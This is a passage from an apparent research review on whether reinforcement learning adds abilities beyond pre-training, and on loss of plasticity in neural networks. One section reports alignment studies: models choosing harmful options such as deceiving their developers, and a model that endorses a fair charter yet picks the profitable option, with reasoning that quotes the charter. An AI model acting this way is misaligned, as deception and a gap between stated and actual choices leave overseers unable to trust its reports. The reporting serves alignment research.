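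It is less clear whether reinforcement learning can also teach a model to join the steps. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) cites experiments by Yuan and colleagues in which a model that knew the individual skills learned from reward to combine them. It concludes that shifting probability among complete solutions cannot explain all the gains. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that models trained on Countdown could solve problems with more numbers and with arrangements of operations they had not seen in training. But in *Select and Improve* (2026), a model that knew each sub-skill made no progress in reinforcement learning unless its supervised training had included two-part chains of sub-problems. When it had, reinforcement learning extended the chains to three to five parts. The results may differ because the models' earlier training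 included different amounts of combining, which is hard to measure outside synthetic tasks.

### The dispute in late 2026

Most recent evidence on standard problems favours selection. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) divides the gain in pass@1 into finishing answers, reliability, and "reach", meaning problems that only the trained model solves. It finds that reinforcement learning rarely adds reach. It also cites an earlier count in which 0 to 1 percent of the problems in two maths benchmarks were solved only by the trained model, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem.

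A single crossing of the curves can be weak evidence, though. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised a 14-billion-weight Qwen3 model's pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633, a drop that would be one problem on a 30-problem test. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) shows that limits on answer length can create or hide a crossing. Starting models tend to write longer answers, so a tight limit cuts off more of their answers. For one pair of models tested on 1,000 problems, the trained model's disadvantage became statistically clear only at the longest of three limits, 32,000 tokens. In that case, better measurement strengthened Yue and colleagues' claim.

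*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) offers a theory of the crossing. In its idealised model, reinforcement learning multiplies the base model's probability of using each solution strategy by a factor that grows exponentially with the strategy's advantage, so a strategy that starts with zero probability stays at zero. But the theory assumes a fixed list of strategies, so it cannot represent a new strategy that the network assembles from familiar steps.

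The clearest recent counterexample is *AuXSpec* (2026), in which models write formal specifications for programs. At 256 attempts, the reinforcement-trained model solved 96.3 percent of 300 problems, and the model it started from solved 85.7 percent. The trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model didn't, and missed one that the starting model solved. The gap was 13.0 points at 128 attempts and 10.6 at 256, so more sampling might narrow it further. The starting model had already been fine-tuned on the task, so this isn't a comparison with a base model.

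These results fit Zhang and colleagues' account better than either extreme. On common maths and programming problems, reinforcement learning mainly makes the model more reliable on problems it could already solve. It can also extend what the model solves when pre-training covered a task only thinly but taught the component skills. Comparing models before and after reinforcement learning is harder for the strongest commercial models, because their developers do not release the base versions.

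### Whether pre-trained dispositions survive

Pre-training can affect how a model tends to behave as well as what it can do. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pre-trained four models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each, varying only the text about AI. They then told each model that it was an AI assistant, described situations to it, and asked it to choose between an acceptable action and a harmful one, such as deceiving its developers. The table shows how often the base models chose the harmful action. The questions are in two groups, and the researchers had generated synthetic documents about similar situations only for the first.

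| Text about AI in pre-training | Questions with related documents (%) | Other questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 |
| Most text about AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Ordinary text plus 1% about AIs behaving badly | 51 | 40 |
| Ordinary text plus 1% about AIs behaving well | 9 | 6 |

All four models then had the same supervised training on conversations and the same training on pairs of better and worse answers. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs still chose the harmful action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text. Not every difference survived, since the model trained on extra stories of bad behaviour ended up better than the one trained on ordinary text. The researchers trained only one model of each kind, measured choices between two written options, and did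 not test reinforcement learning with checked answers.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tests inductive bias directly, using models that had to choose a ship's crew. During mid-training, some models trained on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, and others trained on text about dispatchers who maximise profit. The models then learned from 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice, so the examples favoured neither. When the motives later conflicted, the charter-trained model followed the charter 90 percent of the time, and the profit-trained model chose profit 92 percent.

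This bias was easy to override. Replacing 164 of the examples, or 2 percent, with ones that favoured profit cut the charter-trained model's rate from 90 to 13 percent. The model still endorsed the charter when asked about it, so its statements no longer predicted its choices.

The method of later training also mattered. In a different model, charter mid-training had a 34-point advantage over a control after supervised training on the ambiguous examples. After reinforcement learning on the same kind of task, without written reasoning, the advantage was only 8 points, and both the mid-trained model and the control mostly chose profit. When the model could reason in writing, it moderately preferred the charter, and reinforcement learning slightly reduced that preference. It sometimes quoted the charter in its reasoning but still chose the cheaper crew.

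Smaller studies also suggest that whether the effects of earlier training persist depends on the content of later training. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) studied models whose mid-training had encouraged compassion towards animals. Supervised training on general helpfulness lowered their compassion scores below those of the original base model, while training on programming left them close to the base model's. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) found that the final part of pre-training affected how a model later learned to refuse requests, but found no stable effect on its broader values.

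Pre-training can also influence reinforcement learning through the reward. When no program can check an answer, developers often train a reward model, a language model that learns from human preferences to score answers. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built on Llama favoured words related to agency, such as achievement and power, while those built on Google's Gemma favoured words related to communion, such as care and friendship. The paper traced these biases to the pre-trained models. Using such a reward model to train another network passes on the reward model's bias, even if that network's own pre-training was different.

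## Earlier training that leaves a network harder to change

Pre-training can bias a network towards the wrong solution to a later task, as when diagonal networks inherited irrelevant features. It can also leave a network less able to learn anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. This differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which a network learns the new task but forgets the old one. In *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024) count plasticity as lost if a network can no longer reduce its error as effectively as a randomly initialized one. Other studies compare a network only with an earlier version of itself.

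Most of the evidence comes from networks first trained with labels or rewards on the same task or a similar one. The main exceptions are studies of language models.

### Warm starts

*On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (Ash and Adams, 2019) compares two ways of training an image classifier. One network started from random weights and trained on all the images. The other had a warm start, meaning that it trained on a random half of the images before training on the full set. The table shows percentage accuracy on new images after training with the Adam optimiser.

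| Classifier and image set | Random start | Warm start |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 78.0 | 74.4 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 41.4 | 35.0 |
| ResNet, house numbers | 93.6 | 93.5 |
| Logistic regression, CIFAR-10 | 33.8 | 33.3 |

The two ResNets fitted the CIFAR-10 training images equally well, so the warm start had not reduced plasticity as Lyle and colleagues define it, but it had changed which solution the network found. Logistic regression has no separate local minima where training can get stuck, and the warm start hardly changed its accuracy.

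A few passes through the first half of the images were enough to make the network perform worse after further training than one trained from scratch. Some combinations of learning rate and batch size closed this gap, but training then took about as long as starting from scratch, and the final weights had little in common with those from the earlier training.

Ash and Adams noticed that unfamiliar images produced much larger gradients than familiar ones during the second stage. Their remedy, shrink and perturb, changes every weight θ before new data arrive:

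θ ← λθ + p

where λ is between 0 and 1 and p is a little random noise. Suppose a network has three layers of rectified units without constant terms, and scores the right class 5 points above the only alternative. Its confidence in the right class is 99.3 percent. If λ is 0.6, the scores shrink by a factor of 0.6³, or 0.216. The right class still wins, but confidence drops to 74.6 percent, so familiar images produce sizeable gradients again. When new images arrived 1,000 at a time, this setting matched the accuracy of retraining from scratch and took much less time.

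Ash and Adams also pre-trained networks on one image set and then trained them on another, which is closer to task-agnostic pre-training. Pre-training often helped when the second set was small and hurt when it was large. When the two sets were very different, it sometimes hurt regardless of the second set's size. Kaiming He and colleagues found no such loss in object detection. Ash and Adams used neither data augmentation nor a learning-rate schedule, so a better training recipe might have reduced the harm.

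### Overfitting to early experience

A poor start can do more damage in reinforcement learning because the agent collects its own data. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) had an agent controlling a four-legged robot collect 100 steps of experience, then updated its networks on those steps 100,000 times. The agent had not recovered after almost a million more steps of normal training.

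An agent failed because it made nine updates per step. A newly initialized copy improved quickly when given the failed agent's stored experience, so the experience was good enough to learn from and the problem lay in the failed agent's weights.

Nikishin and colleagues therefore reset part of the network at regular intervals but kept the stored experience. In Atari games with 100,000 steps each, this raised the average of the middle half of scores from 0.380 to 0.478 of the human level. On simulated control tasks, it raised that average from 501 to 656 for agents that received coordinates and from 569 to 762 for agents that received images. Erasing the stored experience as well badly hurt performance.

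Resetting the whole network worked for agents that received coordinates. In Atari, resetting only the last of five layers worked best, probably because the layers below it contained features that take longer to learn. This suggests keeping a pre-trained encoder and replacing the layers above it if learning stalls. But each agent had trained on one task with one reward throughout, so the experiment did not test resets on a pre-trained network.

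### Long sequences of tasks

In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained networks on thousands of tasks in a row. Each task was to distinguish two classes of ImageNet photographs, such as cats and houses. The networks reached up to 88 percent accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they did about as well as a linear classifier, or worse. With well-chosen settings, performance rose before it fell, so earlier training helped at first.

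In another test, a network learned to classify five image categories, then ten, and so on up to 100. It initially did better than networks retrained from scratch on the same categories. After 40 categories it fell behind, and by the end its accuracy was 5 percent lower.

Loss of plasticity also appeared when the task stayed the same. A simulated ant trained with PPO improved for about 3 million steps, but then its performance collapsed, and by 20 million steps it was failing in every episode. Reinforcement learning can cause this problem without any pre-training because an agent's behaviour and value estimates keep changing as it learns. Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023) found in *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* that agents cycling through several Atari games also lost their ability to learn good policies.

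Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, measures each unit's usefulness by a running average of its activity multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights. It occasionally replaces the least useful unit with one that has random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero, so the new unit does not affect the network's output at first. In the image experiment with growing categories, the method replaced one unit in a 512-unit layer about every 200 updates, and the network no longer lost plasticity.

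These results are weak evidence about what happens when pre-training is followed by one later task. Dohare and colleagues acknowledge that plasticity loss may not occur over a small number of tasks. The loss also depends on how abruptly the task changes. Lyle and colleagues found that changing 1 percent of the labels at a time barely affected later learning, while changing many at once seriously impaired it. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) likewise found that gradual change largely preserves plasticity.

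### Language models with too much pre-training

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) studied task-agnostic pre-training directly. They took versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, from different points in its pre-training and fine-tuned each to follow instructions, choosing the best learning rate for each.

Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens of pre-training. But after fine-tuning, the 3-trillion-token version scored up to 3 percent lower on following instructions than the 2.3-trillion-token version, and about 2 percent lower on science questions. It performed at the level of a version pre-trained on 1.5 trillion tokens.

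The decline did not affect every model or task. When OLMo-1B was fine-tuned to answer questions about images, its score on that task did not fall, although some of its other abilities declined. Models with 7 billion weights showed no decline up to 3 trillion tokens. At that point, OLMo-1B had trained on about 3,000 tokens per weight, compared with about 430 for a 7-billion-weight model.

All the OLMo-1B versions came from one training run, in which the learning rate fell as the number of tokens rose. Springer and colleagues therefore trained smaller models from scratch on 4 to 128 billion tokens, reducing the learning rate to zero in every run. At a fixed fine-tuning learning rate, longer pre-training still led to more forgetting of the original text. Performance on some of the new tasks also got worse, even when they tuned that rate.

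Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, measured how well language models learn new text after earlier training. They trained models with 5 to 314 million weights on eight languages in turn and repeated this cycle, using 5 billion tokens of each language every time. After each cycle, they trained a copy of each model on Vietnamese and recorded how fast its error fell. The models learned Vietnamese more easily at first, but later found it harder. The two smallest began to get worse after the first cycle, while one with 83 million weights improved until the seventh.

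They estimated that the decline begins after

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269

blocks of 5 billion tokens, where P is the number of weights outside the embedding table. Doubling the size of the model delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. For a billion weights the formula gives 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens, which is close to where OLMo-1B got worse. But this extrapolates well beyond the largest model tested, and the two studies measured different kinds of harm.

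The three smallest models also declined when all eight languages were mixed throughout training, so switching between languages was not the only cause. However, the decline was relative to each model's own earlier performance. A model that had declined could still learn Vietnamese much faster than a randomly initialized one.

### Inactive units

A rectified unit outputs zero for every input if the weighted sum it receives is always negative. No gradient then passes through it, so its incoming weights stop changing. In the network whose performance collapsed on Dohare and colleagues' simulated ant task, most units had become inactive.

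A sudden change of task can leave a network harder to change. The Adam optimiser divides each step by a running estimate of the gradient's size, and that estimate adjusts slowly. With common settings, if a gradient that has long been 0.01 jumps to 1, Adam's next step is about three times its normal size. In *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*, Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023) found that such jumps inactivated most of the units in a digit classifier. Changing Adam's settings prevented the failure, which is causal evidence that the abrupt change did its damage through the optimiser.

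Inactive units are only one cause of lost plasticity, since networks whose units always pass some gradient lose it too. In Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues' 12-million-weight model, learning kept getting worse after the fifth cycle even though the share of inactive units did not rise.

### Growing weights

Weights often grow during long training. *SingularClip* (2026) explains that this growth slows learning in networks with normalisation, even at a constant learning rate. If a normalised layer's weights double, its gradient halves, so a plain gradient step makes a quarter of the relative change to the weights.

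Of the four mechanisms, weight growth has the best causal support, which comes from experiments that limit it. Dohare and colleagues largely prevented plasticity loss in several tests by penalising large weights. Lyle and colleagues (2024) found that combining weight decay with layer normalisation, which keeps the inputs to each layer's units at a stable scale, worked better than either alone. These interventions also change other things about training, so they do not prove that weight size alone causes plasticity loss.

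Weight size is still a poor indicator of lost plasticity. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning with Adaptive Linearity Injection* (2025) found that weights grew just as steadily on tasks where networks kept their plasticity. Small weights can even be a symptom of damage, because weight decay shrinks the weights of inactive units with nothing to counteract it, as *Load Balancing Neurons* (2026) points out.

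### Falling rank

The rank of a representation is roughly the number of independent directions in which its activity varies. Dohare and colleagues measured it by counting how many singular values, starting with the largest, must be added to exceed 99 percent of the sum of all of them. If the values are 50, 30, 19.5 and 0.5, the rank is 3. If they are 99.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, the rank is 1, and a new readout has little variation to use outside a single direction.

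Rank and performance fell together in Dohare and colleagues' experiments, but this does not show which caused which. In 2023 Lyle and colleagues trained 128 agents and compared their plasticity with feature rank, weight rank, weight size and the number of inactive units. Each measure correlated positively with plasticity on some tasks and negatively on others. None of them can therefore be a complete explanation, but any of them could still contribute, because different causes can mask each other. For example, a network whose units have all become inactive has lost its plasticity, but its weights have stopped growing.

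A related problem, in which one direction in a network's features dominates the rest, has some experimental support. In 2024 Lyle and colleagues pre-trained networks to predict random numbers with a constant added. The larger the constant, the worse the networks later learned new targets, apparently because the direction encoding the constant dominated the other features. Value estimates in reinforcement learning can have the same effect because they can be large. For example, an agent that earns 1 at every step with a discount of 0.99 has to learn values near 100.

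In *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Prakash, He and colleagues looked at the curvature of the error on the new task. Before networks failed to learn, the error had become nearly flat along most directions in weight space, which left gradient descent with little slope to follow.

### Rising sensitivity

Overtrained language models have a different problem. Small changes to their weights do too much damage to their existing abilities. Springer and colleagues added random noise of a fixed size to the weights of models at different stages of pre-training. The noise increased error more in models that had been pre-trained for longer.

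They explained this with a two-layer linear network that learns features one at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength s lowers the error by s². If noise of variance γ² is then added to every weight, having learned that feature also raises the expected error by 2dγ²s, where d is the width of the network. If 2dγ² is 0.5, a feature of strength 2 lowers the error by 4 and raises it by 1, so learning it still helps after the noise. A feature of strength 0.2 lowers the error by 0.04 but raises it by 0.10, so learning it leaves the noisy network worse off. Late pre-training on weak features can therefore reduce the model's error before noise is added but increase it afterward.

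Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attribute the sensitivity to the falling learning rate. On an error curve ½aw², where a is the curvature, a gradient step of size η multiplies w by 1 − ηa. Training leaves the valley if ηa is above 2, so a rate of 0.1 allows a curvature up to 20 and a rate of 0.01 allows up to 200. Lower rates therefore let a model settle in a narrower valley, where later training at a higher rate does more damage. In SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, sensitivity and forgetting stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and rose sharply once the rate fell.

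The timing suggests a causal link, but Rofin and colleagues do not claim to have proved one. The final learning rate cannot explain all of Springer and colleagues' results, because their small models all ended at a rate of zero. Longer runs did spend more steps at low rates, which might explain some of the difference. Neither explanation accounts for the slowdown in Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues' models, whose learning rate stayed constant after a short warm-up.

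### Keeping a pre-trained network trainable

Some remedies apply during pre-training. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) found in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* that models pre-trained with stronger weight decay gained more from fine-tuning. Some models that were worse after pre-training ended up better after fine-tuning, so the base model with the lowest pre-training error may not be the best one to choose. Rofin and colleagues recommend keeping the learning rate higher in pre-training and, in fine-tuning, using the smallest learning rate at which the model still learns the new task.

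These studies used supervised fine-tuning, and Springer and colleagues left reinforcement learning to future work. Reinforcement learning may do less damage, since Shenfeld and colleagues found that it tends to stay closer to the original policy. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* found that reinforcement learning improved its model's performance in mathematics even when applied early in pre-training. But that pre-training stopped at 50 billion tokens, a fiftieth of the number after which OLMo-1B began to decline, so the experiment provides little evidence about overtraining.

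The closest evidence on reinforcement learning in language models concerns too much supervised fine-tuning, not task-agnostic pre-training. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) found that overtrained models produced large gradients during reinforcement learning, but their weights changed little and their performance barely improved. It proposes repairing such a model by blending it with its base version and resetting the units that contribute most to abnormal outputs.

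For agents in games and control tasks, layer normalisation is safer than weight penalties, the remedy Lyle and colleagues combined it with. Layer normalisation improved performance across Atari games and control tasks, while weight penalties interfered with learning in Atari. Penalties helped Dohare and colleagues' ant, but they made the weights so small that the agent could not commit to good behaviour. Continual backpropagation with a slight penalty did better. Because it replaces only little-used units, it also seems better suited to a pre-trained network than a full reset, which would erase what the network learned in pre-training. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) describes a newer method that chooses which units to reset by the size of their gradients instead of their activity.

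Earlier reinforcement learning can also make a network easier to train. In *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026), two copies of a language model received the same rewards in a game, but only one copy's rewards depended on its own answers. That copy later learned a new task faster. The other learned about as fast as a copy that had received no rewards, so the difference came mainly from the benefit of control rather than harm from its absence.
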